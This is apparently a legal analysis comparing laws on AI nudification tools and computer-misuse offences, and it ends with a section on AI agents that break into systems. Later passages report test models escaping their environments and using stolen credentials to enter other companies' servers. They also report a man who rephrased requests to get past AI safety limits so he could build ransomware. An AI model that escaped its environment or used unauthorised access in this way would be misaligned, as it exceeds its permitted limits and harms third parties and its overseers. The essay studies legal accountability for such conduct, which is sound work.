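The test is less clear for people who know only part of a project. A freelance programmer might write code for separating bodies from clothing for a client who claims to run an online fashion shop but is actually building a nudification app. The code helps to create intimate images, and someone who knew the client's plan would say that was its purpose. The Act does not specify whether the reasonable person is assumed to know only what the programmer could have known.

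#### Hosts and company officers

Internet services get more protection than makers. A service that merely carries data is not liable. One that stores a user's upload is not liable if it did not know the file was a generator and promptly removed it or blocked access to it after finding out. The definition of an internet service is wide enough to include websites where people share AI models. This matters because public hosting sites held about 35,000 model variants that could make non-consensual images of particular people, according to research cited by Mai and colleagues.

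If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived at it is guilty as well. Connivance roughly means knowing about something and letting it happen. The prosecutor therefore has to prove more about a director's state of mind than about the company's.

### Strict liability and the right to a fair trial

The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on the bill's human rights implications, accepts that section 66I creates strict liability offences and that its defence reverses the burden of proof. It argues that both are compatible with the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

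On strict liability, it relies on *R v G* (2008). A 15-year-old boy had pleaded guilty to raping a girl under 13 on the basis that he had believed she was 15, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction. The judges held that Article 6 concerns the fairness of the trial, not which facts Parliament chooses to make criminal. An Article 6 challenge to strict liability under section 66I is therefore very unlikely to succeed in an English court. But the case cannot show that the offence is fair, because it leaves the content of the criminal law to Parliament.

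A better argument for the offence is that it is less strict than its label suggests. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a reasonable person would have recognised what the tool was for, so most convicted developers will at least have ignored something obvious, which is close to negligence. The freelance programmer is the exception, if the court considers circumstances that the programmer had no way of knowing.

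The reverse burden is easier to attack. The Home Office argues that developers know what precautions they took and can prove them, and that making prosecutors disprove the defence would greatly limit their ability to bring cases. The House of Lords accepted similar reasoning in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), which concerned a man found drunk in charge of a car. The law required him to prove that he was unlikely to drive it, and the judges allowed this partly because he was best placed to know. In a terrorism case decided at the same time, however, they interpreted a reverse burden so that the defendant only had to raise some evidence for the defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it. They worried that the offence could cover blameless people who would find the defence almost impossible to prove.

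Section 66I falls between the two cases. The drunk-in-charge offence carried at most three months in prison and the terrorism offence ten years. A company that runs its generator on its own servers has records of its filters, tests and complaints, so the government's argument applies well to it. The argument applies less well to a volunteer who published code and cannot see how others use it. The defence also requires *all* reasonable steps, so the volunteer may need an expert to testify that there was no other reasonable step to take.

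The burden matters most in close cases. If jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer took all reasonable steps, they must convict. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the same jurors would have to acquit. The basic offence also covers tools for consensual images, so the defence separates a harmful business from a legitimate one, which is a good reason for a court to put the burden on the prosecution. The government's case is reasonable but untested. Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that nobody had yet been prosecuted under the generator laws.

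### Generators of child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a separate offence, section 46A, for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. It covers possessing such a tool as well as making, adapting or supplying one, and the maximum sentence is five years. There is no defence of taking reasonable steps to ensure consent, since a child cannot consent to such images.

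The fault rules are also different. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Another defence protects a person who received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is open to someone charged with making a generator.

Section 46A has no reasonable-person test. Its wording, "made or adapted for use for" creating child abuse images, sounds more like a reference to the maker's purpose. Mai and colleagues' description of an intent-based offence therefore fits section 46A better than section 66I, although neither uses the word "intention". In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. That is a fair reading of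 "for use for", but a court would apply the statute, which contains no exemption for developers.

The government put this offence in the bill before it proposed section 66I, but the ban on adult tools took effect first. In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 46A, and its equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as not in force.

### Function, design and sole intent in American states

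American states have chosen different tests for when a tool is illegal. According to Mai and colleagues, Minnesota's law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person. They also may not nudify pictures for users or advertise the service. The test is what the service does, so a company cannot avoid liability by proving that it intended a different use. Minnesota exempts tools that need a person's "individualized technological or artistic skill", which presumably protects conventional photo editors.

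Tennessee punishes people who knowingly produce, distribute or possess a tool designed to create child sexual abuse material. Whether a tool was designed for that purpose depends on its features and how its maker built it. Possession is enough for an offence, but the prosecutor has to prove knowledge, whereas in England a defendant charged with possession would have to disprove it.

Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The law is civil rather than criminal, and its test is the hardest of the three to meet. Requiring sole intent protects general-purpose developers very well, but it also gives makers of nudification apps an easy way to argue that the law does not apply to them. They can add a tool for changing a photograph's background and claim a second purpose, which is difficult to dismiss.

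### The European Union's ban

The European Union added nudification to the AI Act's list of banned practices in 2026. The European Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the ban to outrage over nudes made with the chatbot Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

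The new parts of Article 5 forbid placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to providers only when making such material is the system's intended purpose, or when the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.

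The EU goes furthest beyond a purpose test in the second situation, because a company can break the rule through carelessness. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) suggest safeguards such as removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider whose system is meant for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

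The ban applies to deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, only if they use it to make the prohibited material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague for himself therefore seems to fall outside the EU ban, and only national criminal law can deal with him.

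The English and European rules also cover different material. The EU ban does not apply if the picture leaves intimate parts covered, whereas the English definition can include a person in underwear. An app that only strips people to their underwear could therefore be illegal in England but fall outside the EU ban. But the EU ban covers sexual audio, which section 66I does not.

The ban is a regulatory rule, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). These fines are likely to threaten a large company more than an English criminal fine would, but they may do little to deter an anonymous developer with no assets in Europe. States can still prosecute the same conduct as a crime, although the recitals approved by the Council of the EU (2026) include a reminder not to punish anyone twice.

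EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises legislators for rushing the ban through a simplification bill when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. EDRi also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU bans. Section 66I is stricter on exports, because a developer who builds a nudification app in England commits the offence wherever the customers live.

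### Three products under six laws

The table shows how each law would probably treat the company or developer behind each of three products. The first is a nudification app that is advertised as able to "undress" any woman in a photograph and has no check for consent. The second is a general image editor, marketed for retouching holiday pictures, that usually carries out a typed request to remove someone's clothes. The third is an open-weight image model, which anybody can download, run and modify. Its developer meant it for general illustration, and it makes poor nudes of real people until someone trains it further.

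| Law | Nudification app | Editor with weak safeguards | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 66I | Guilty | Depends on the circumstances | Probably not guilty |
| England and Wales, section 46A, once in force | Guilty only if made for child images | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Minnesota | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Tennessee | Covered only if designed for child images | Not covered | Not covered |
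| Texas | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, Article 5 | Covered | Covered if misuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Depends on how much modification it needs |

It is easy to show that the app is banned, except in Texas and under the two laws limited to child abuse material. Its maker is unlikely to succeed with the English defence because it took no steps at all.

The photo editor is a harder case and may be the more common problem. In a study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put faces on nude images, and 70 per cent did. Under section 66I, the prosecutor must first show that a reasonable person would consider the editor to be supplied for making intimate images, but a reasonable person would probably say it is for editing photographs. The company's weak safeguards are not an offence by themselves, and its defence matters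 only if the prosecutor meets this test. The answer could change if the company learned that thousands of customers were making nudes and then began to advertise how few requests it refused.

The EU and Minnesota rules deal with the editor more directly. Minnesota's test depends on whether users can nudify people with it. The EU's test depends on whether they can do so predictably and whether the company did enough to stop them. The EU test is fairer to a company whose good filters occasionally fail, but Minnesota's is simpler to apply because a regulator can try the product without judging its engineering.

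Most laws distinguish the original developer of the open-weight model from anyone who adapts it. A man who trains the model to make nudes of real women and uploads the result commits the section 66I offence, but the original developer probably does not. In Minnesota, it is unclear whether a developer still "controls" software that strangers run on their own computers.

The EU position depends on what counts as significant technical modification. It is unclear whether using a LoRA qualifies, since training one can take just an evening and downloading someone else's takes less time. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model without an interface as a component of a system, so someone who offers the model through a website is easier to regulate than someone who only publishes the files. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's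 *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### When a model counts as made for abuse

Advertising, file names and saved prompts are often enough to establish what a tool is for. Mai and colleagues examine cases without this evidence, such as when investigators seize a device that holds an image model but no prompts or pictures. Showing that the model can make abusive images proves little, because many general models can. The prosecutor needs evidence that someone specialised it for that purpose, and there is no agreed way to measure specialisation.

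One approach is to look for abuse images in the training data. Software can estimate whether a model learned from a particular picture, but it produces too many false positives to be reliable in court. It works better on small add-ons such as LoRAs, which tend to memorise their few training pictures. The investigator also has to know which picture to look for. This is easier for child abuse material, because the Home Office keeps a database of millions of known images, but police have no such collection of ordinary photographs, such as a woman's holiday pictures copied by a colleague.

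Another approach is to measure what the model tends to produce (its propensity) or how much it adds to what people could already make (its uplift). The two measures can give different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model returns a nude for 2 out of 100 neutral prompts and a seized version returns one for 60. The seized version's high propensity suggests that someone specialised it for nudity. But if a man trains a LoRA only on clothed photographs of his colleague, it might still return 2 nudes out of 100. Its propensity would be low, but it would provide uplift when he combined it with a model that can already draw nudes, because it would add her likeness.

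Mai et al. regard such combinations as an open problem, since neither file generates abuse images by itself. The wording of section 66I may partly solve it, because a LoRA of the colleague can "facilitate" the creation of an image. But a LoRA trained on clothed pictures could equally have been made for a birthday card, so the prosecutor would need other evidence of its purpose.

Running a suspect model to see what it makes can also create new abuse images, so researchers have tried to classify models without generating any. One method feeds random noise through a model with its LoRA attached, records the activity inside the network, and uses it to judge whether the LoRA was specialised for child abuse material. The methods that Mai and colleagues review detect categories of content, not particular people, so they are less useful for intimate deepfakes of adults, where the prosecutor may need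 to link the model to a real woman. The researchers also want to know whether such methods work on other kinds of model and against people who try to evade them.

### The technology testing defence

Tool bans create a problem for developers who want to check their own safeguards. A company can use pictures of consenting volunteers to test whether its editor makes nudes of real adults, but it cannot run a similar test for child abuse images, because making one is a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter.

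Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this with a technology testing defence. It lets the government authorise approved organisations to test whether AI systems can produce child abuse images or intimate images of adults. According to the Home Office's factsheet, ministers could also permit these organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for this purpose. Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the defence was not yet operational, and that American law had no equivalent. Until the government authorises testers, British developers have to rely on substitutes, such as testing for other kinds of prohibited content, without knowing how well the results apply to the images covered by the defence.

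The EU's recitals treat attempts to break a system's safeguards as a legitimate use when the aim is to check compliance with the ban. But this depends on a defence in national law, so a developer's test may be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

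## Applying the choice to cybercrime and to AI agents

Computer-crime law faced the same choice long before deepfakes. In the mid-1980s two British hackers, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, got into Prestel, an online information service, and into Prince Philip's mailbox on it. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, on the theory that entering someone else's password created a false document, but in 1988 the House of Lords ruled that this was not forgery. Parliament responded with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which bans some conduct outright and makes other offences depend on harm the offender intended, risked or caused.

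### Access, damage and tools in English law

Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not damage or read anything, or even get in, so someone who tries to guess a colleague's email password is guilty even if the guess is wrong. The maximum sentence is two years.

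Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act* requires no harm, but its fault element is harder to prove than the one for making intimate deepfakes. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on the Act, the defendant must have known that the access was unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough. Someone who only suspects that he lacks permission is therefore not guilty. By contrast, a man who makes an intimate deepfake of a woman in the unreasonable belief that she agreed to it is guilty under section 66E of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*.

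Section 2 raises the maximum sentence to five years if the intruder intended to commit a further serious offence such as theft, whether or not he did so. Singapore's version covers only further offences that involve property, fraud, dishonesty or bodily harm. Suki notes that this excludes someone who hacks an AI system to make it spread propaganda, although Singapore's basic offence of unauthorised access would still cover the break-in.

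Section 3 is harm-based but does not require actual harm. It covers any act that a person knows is unauthorised, if he intends it to impair a computer or block access to data, or is reckless about whether it will. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors use the section against people who flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided on an earlier version of the section, a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company does not consent to a flood of email just by accepting ordinary email.

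Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 to deal with attacks on things like power grids and hospitals. The act must cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or create a significant risk of it, and the offender must have intended that damage or been reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act threatened lives, health or national security. The section also makes causation easier to prove, because the act need not be the only or main cause of the damage. If a hospital's backup system fails during an attack because staff neglected it, the attacker is still liable.

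Section 3A of the Act makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used for one of these crimes, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. Obtaining a program with that intention is also an offence, but the guidance confirms that possession alone is not. Section 3A depends on what the supplier actually intended or believed, while the ban on nudification tools depends on what a reasonable person would think. Security staff use many of the same programs as criminals, so both would be guilty under a test based only on what a program can do.

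The belief test fits general AI models badly. Suppose a model has a million users, and one in 10,000 of them will use it to break into a computer. The developer believes that any given user is unlikely to do this, but that about 100 of them will. The Act does not define "likely" or specify which of these beliefs counts. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a program is in wide legitimate use and whether its maker developed it solely for crime. These factors protect the developer of a general model, but not someone who retrains one and sells it for hacking. The text of the offence does not include this protection, so it depends on prosecutors' discretion.

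### Damage and loss in American law

The main American cybercrime statute is the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (CFAA) of 1986. Above the Law, a legal news site, calls it "infamously broad", and the main reason is paragraph (a)(2). This covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains information. The prosecutor does not have to prove damage. The computer can be practically any machine on the internet, and reading a file counts as obtaining information.

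Paragraph (a)(5) contains three offences that require damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The most serious covers someone who intentionally causes damage by sending a program or command. Another covers an intruder who recklessly damages a system. The third covers an intruder who causes both damage and loss, even if they were not at fault for either. For example, a student who breaks into a university server to look around commits the third offence if they accidentally crash it and cause the university a loss.

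Loss is defined separately and includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing the system and revenue lost while it was down. If the attack had a serious consequence, the maximum sentence rises from one year to ten for the first damage offence and five for the second. The most common such consequence is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, but injury, a threat to public safety and damage to ten or more computers also count. A victim generally needs one of these consequences to sue, too.

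An intruder who copies a bakery's customer list without changing it is guilty under paragraph (a)(2), but the damage offences probably do not apply because he impaired nothing. The bakery can also sue him if it pays investigators $8,000, but probably not if it pays them $3,000. Whether a victim meets the threshold therefore depends partly on how much it spends, which is a rough guide to how badly the intruder behaved.

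| Offence | Harm to be proved | Fault element | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | None | Intent to get access, knowing it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| UK, section 3 | None | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairment | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Serious damage, or a significant risk of it | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about serious damage | 14 years, or life |
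| UK, section 3A | None | Intent, or belief that criminal use is likely | 2 years |
| US, (a)(2) | None | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 if for gain or another listed reason |
| US, (a)(5)(A) | Damage | Intent to cause damage | 1 year, or 10 with a listed consequence; more for serious injury or death |
| US, (a)(5)(B) | Damage | Intentional access, recklessness about damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed consequence |
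| US, (a)(5)(C) | Damage and loss | Intentional access only | 1 year |

An offence that does not require damage depends heavily on what "authorised" means. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its ruling, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders, and not by opening permitted files for an improper reason. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. On the government's reading, an employee who checked the sports news on a work computer against company policy could have committed a crime.

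After *Van Buren*, a bad motive does not make permitted access a crime under this provision. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

English law is stricter on employees. In *Allison* (2002), the House of Lords held that an employee commits the section 1 offence by knowingly opening accounts outside her authority, if the employer has clearly defined the limits. English prosecutors charge police officers who search databases out of curiosity or for friends, so an officer who did what Van Buren did could well be convicted in England.

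### What the treaties leave to states

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 states have joined, requires members to criminalise hacking but lets them choose between these designs. Under Article 2, states must punish intentional access to a computer system "without right". A state that adds no further conditions has an offence much like section 1. States may also require that the intruder broke through a security measure, had a dishonest intent such as obtaining data, or entered a system linked to another one.

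Article 3 covers the interception of private transmissions and offers similar options. Article 4 covers damaging, deleting or altering data, and a state may limit its offence to cases of serious harm. Article 5 has no such option because it applies only to serious hindrance of a computer system. Article 6 covers tools designed or adapted primarily for these crimes, and it requires intent that they be used to commit one. It excludes authorised testing. States may opt out of most of this article, but they must still punish the supply of passwords and access codes for criminal use.

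The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* repeats most of this structure, including the optional requirements of dishonest intent and serious harm. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, when it gained 65 signatories, and stays open for signature until the end of 2026. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the start of 2026 it was still far short of forty.

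It also requires states to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent, and allows them to require an intent to cause harm. A state could therefore comply by enacting an offence like the one in England's repealed revenge porn law. The definition of an intimate image refers to a recording that was private when made, so it does not fit deepfakes well.

Options like these make a treaty easier to join, but they also complicate cooperation. Many countries will extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. If a hacker looked around a system without taking anything, his own country may refuse to extradite him because it doesn't treat that as a crime, even if the victim's country does.

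### The Japanese malware case

Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki, became the first person in Japan convicted of using generative AI to make malware. He could be guilty without hacking anyone. In March 2023 he used free AI tools to get designs for malicious programs and combined them into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he got past the tools' safety limits by rephrasing his requests and finished in under six hours. He told police he wanted "to earn easy money" (The Japan Times, 2024).

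The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) gives the charge as making electronic records containing unauthorised commands. Under article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code, prosecutors must prove that the defendant, without a legitimate reason, made a program that gives a computer commands against its user's wishes, and did so in order to run it on someone else's machine. They do not have to prove that it ran anywhere or damaged anything. Japan enacted the offence in 2011 so that it could join the Budapest Convention.

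In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Hayashi to three years in prison, suspended for four years. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) notes that prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. The malware offence carries at most three, so prosecutors must have based their request on something else too, presumably his use of other people's identities to buy SIM cards, which Protos also reports.

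AI made little difference to the legal analysis, because the offence covers making the program by any method, including writing it by hand. Hayashi would probably have been guilty in England too, under section 3A, because he intended to use the program for extortion. He admitted that purpose, but a hobbyist who asked a model for the same code out of curiosity would be harder to convict, because prosecutors would have to prove a plan to run it on other people's computers.

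Courts can also interpret the word "unauthorised" in a defendant's favour. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court acquitted a web designer whose site had used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without telling them. The judges accepted that the program acted against users' wishes, but held that it was not improper enough to be criminal, since its effect on the computers was small and online advertising works in a similar way. The court considered how much harm the program did, even though the definition of the offence does not mention harm.

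### When nobody told the agent to break in

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a multi-step task, often with internet access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to get information they needed for their task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

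The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the CFAA would probably prohibit what OpenAI's models did if a person had done it. But a program cannot be a defendant, and the offences require a person who acted with intent or knowledge.

Suppose the owner of a travel agency asks an agent to find out what a rival will charge next summer. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the rival's booking system and reports the prices. The owner set a computer to work and wanted the prices, but she did not know that the agent would enter a system without permission, so she has not committed the section 1 offence. If she reads the agent's log, sees what it is doing and tells it to carry on, she is guilty from that point. Telling it to get the prices "however you can" is a harder case. English courts treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming an obvious truth as knowing it, but a vague awareness that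 agents sometimes misbehave is at most recklessness, not knowledge.

In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers asked a computer operator to look up information that they wanted for private reasons. The House of Lords later explained their acquittal by saying that the operator had authority to answer such requests, so nobody had gained unauthorised access. An employee who asks a company's AI assistant to fetch a colleague's file might make the same argument if the company has allowed the assistant to open it.

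The deployer is the company that runs the agent and connects it to a browser and other tools. It may have logs from thousands of customers, and these logs can change its legal position. Section 1 does not require an intention to enter any particular computer. If a company runs 1,000 jobs of the same kind a day and knows that one in ten ends in a break-in, it can be virtually certain that some of today's will. English juries may infer intention from foresight of that kind. However, someone whose state of mind the law attributes to the company must have that knowledge, and an unread log is poor evidence that they did.

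The developer, which trained the model, is usually further from the break-in. If a customer deliberately uses the model to hack someone, the customer is plainly guilty, but the developer is an accomplice only if it took part deliberately. Under American law, knowledge alone does not make it an accomplice, according to an analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site.

In the 2026 incidents, each company was testing its own models, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. There is therefore no dispute about which company was responsible, but the fault element is still missing. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Experts quoted by Tucker thought a criminal case would face an extremely high burden because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack other networks. No prosecutor had filed charges by mid-October, according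 to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

Dropping a damage requirement would not help prosecutors here, because Hugging Face will almost certainly have spent more than $5,000 on its response, and section 1 does not require damage anyway. They lack a defendant who knew that the break-in was happening. The per se offences in computer-crime law work against human hackers because someone who types in a stolen password nearly always knows that he has no right to. When an agent chooses the method, it can break in without any person knowing, so an offence that requires both the act and the knowledge may not apply to anyone.

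Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raised the possibility that the CFAA could still apply to the companies, but the courts have said little about it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken the Act by covertly entering customers' accounts. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) headlined the ruling: "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." Those agents were working for human users, however, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, so the ruling does not settle how the Act applies when an agent breaks in on nobody's behalf.

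### Agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention could give companies a reason to replace employees with software. A company can be liable when an employee knowingly breaks into a rival's system, but it might not be if an AI agent broke in instead. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by holding the people and companies behind the program to objective standards. A court could ask whether those people and companies took reasonable care, or treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

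The concern about incentives is convincing, and reasonable care is a familiar standard in civil law, but it is much harder to apply to crimes. A specific obstacle in English law is the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, under which a jury need not infer intention merely because a result was the natural and probable consequence of an act. If a court attributed intention to a developer because a break-in was foreseeable, it would be convicting the developer of an offence that requires knowledge when the prosecution had proved something closer to negligence. Parliament could choose to punish negligence, but it should do so openly and set a lower maximum sentence.

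Other researchers dispute the premise that programs have no intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention by behaviour. Roughly, an agent intended a result if it would have had no reason to choose its action had the result been guaranteed anyway. On this test, an agent that stole credentials to get information for its task probably intended to enter the server. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could itself satisfy the elements of a crime.

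Deciding whether an AI agent intended a computer break-in would not help a prosecutor much, because the agent's intention is not the developer's. American law makes a company criminally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, but an agent is not an employee, and a court would need new law to treat it as one. Convicting the agent would achieve little, since it has no money to lose and its developer can delete it without a trial.

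### Civil claims and the European response

California's civil law goes further towards holding the companies liable. In September 2026, LASST, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under the state's computer-crime statute, which also allows civil claims. The suit relies on a law, in force since January, that stops a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

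The new law deals with causation and does not change the fault requirement. The computer-crime provision covers someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes access, so LASST still has to prove knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

The state's own case does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about a particular intrusion. In November the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could decide a hacking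 prosecution, but it matters much less in this suit. The state wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, the company will find it increasingly hard to call the next incident a surprise. A prosecutor would still need to know how many tests it ran, because 80 failures in a few hundred tests would make another nearly certain, while 80 in several million would give little reason to expect one in any single test.

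European regulators can act on a different basis, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, so it does not have to show that anyone meant to hack anything. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December it was assessing their replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

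The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers disagree about whether this covers the incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase describes tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly, even when the agent ends up inside another company's servers. The Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly, which their duties require even for internal work.

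Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

A legislature could fill that gap with either kind of offence. A harm-based offence would punish a company that recklessly let an agent loose if the agent then broke into someone's system. It would not punish careful companies, but prosecutors would have to wait for a break-in and then prove what managers had foreseen. A per se offence would punish testing a model with hacking abilities outside a sealed environment, whether or not the model escaped. Duff and Marshall's defence of the drink-drive limit fits this offence well, since developers, like drivers, may overrate their own precautions. But a sealed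 environment would be hard to define. Very few companies run such tests and their methods change quickly, so on Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards, a detailed ban could take a lot of work to write and soon be out of date. A duty of care enforced by a regulator, with a crime reserved for companies that conceal incidents or ignore orders, looks more practical for now.

### Good-faith security research

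Section 1 is so strict that it can punish people who look for security flaws in order to get them fixed. On the last day of 2004 Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant in London, donated £30 through a charity website for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. When no confirmation arrived, he worried that the site was a fake and typed a few characters into the address bar to test it, which set off an alarm. He took and damaged nothing, but a judge convicted him under section 1, with evident regret, and fined him £400. A statute that required damage or a dishonest purpose would not have covered what he did.

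Section 3A of the Act is narrower than some complaints suggest, including ITPro's claim that owning any hacking software is a crime in Britain, even for a security professional. The real problem is how the Act treats unauthorised access. A researcher hired to test a company's systems works lawfully because the company has given permission. But a researcher who notices a flaw in a stranger's website usually cannot confirm it without doing something unauthorised, and a public-spirited motive is no defence.

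Motive and harm can still affect the sentence, but that does not help a researcher who wants to avoid a conviction. Glen Mangham, who broke into Facebook's computers in 2011, said he had meant to report the weaknesses he found. Facebook spent $200,000 responding. The Court of Appeal treated motive, planning and the cost of repair as relevant, and halved his eight-month sentence.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department addressed the problem by telling federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers those who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

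The policy protects researchers only from federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still bring charges, companies can still sue, and a future administration can withdraw the policy. It would probably not have helped OpenAI or Anthropic, because they were testing their own models and breaking into Hugging Face was not part of an effort to make it safer.

British researchers have less to rely on. The Crown Prosecution Service's list of public-interest factors for deciding whether to prosecute includes the damage done and whether the suspect wanted money, but not good-faith research. Campaigners have asked for a statutory defence for years. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. In July 2026 the official copy of section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* listed no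 pending changes. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in late 2025 for researchers who promptly report what they find, avoid disruptive methods and seek no profit beyond their ordinary pay.

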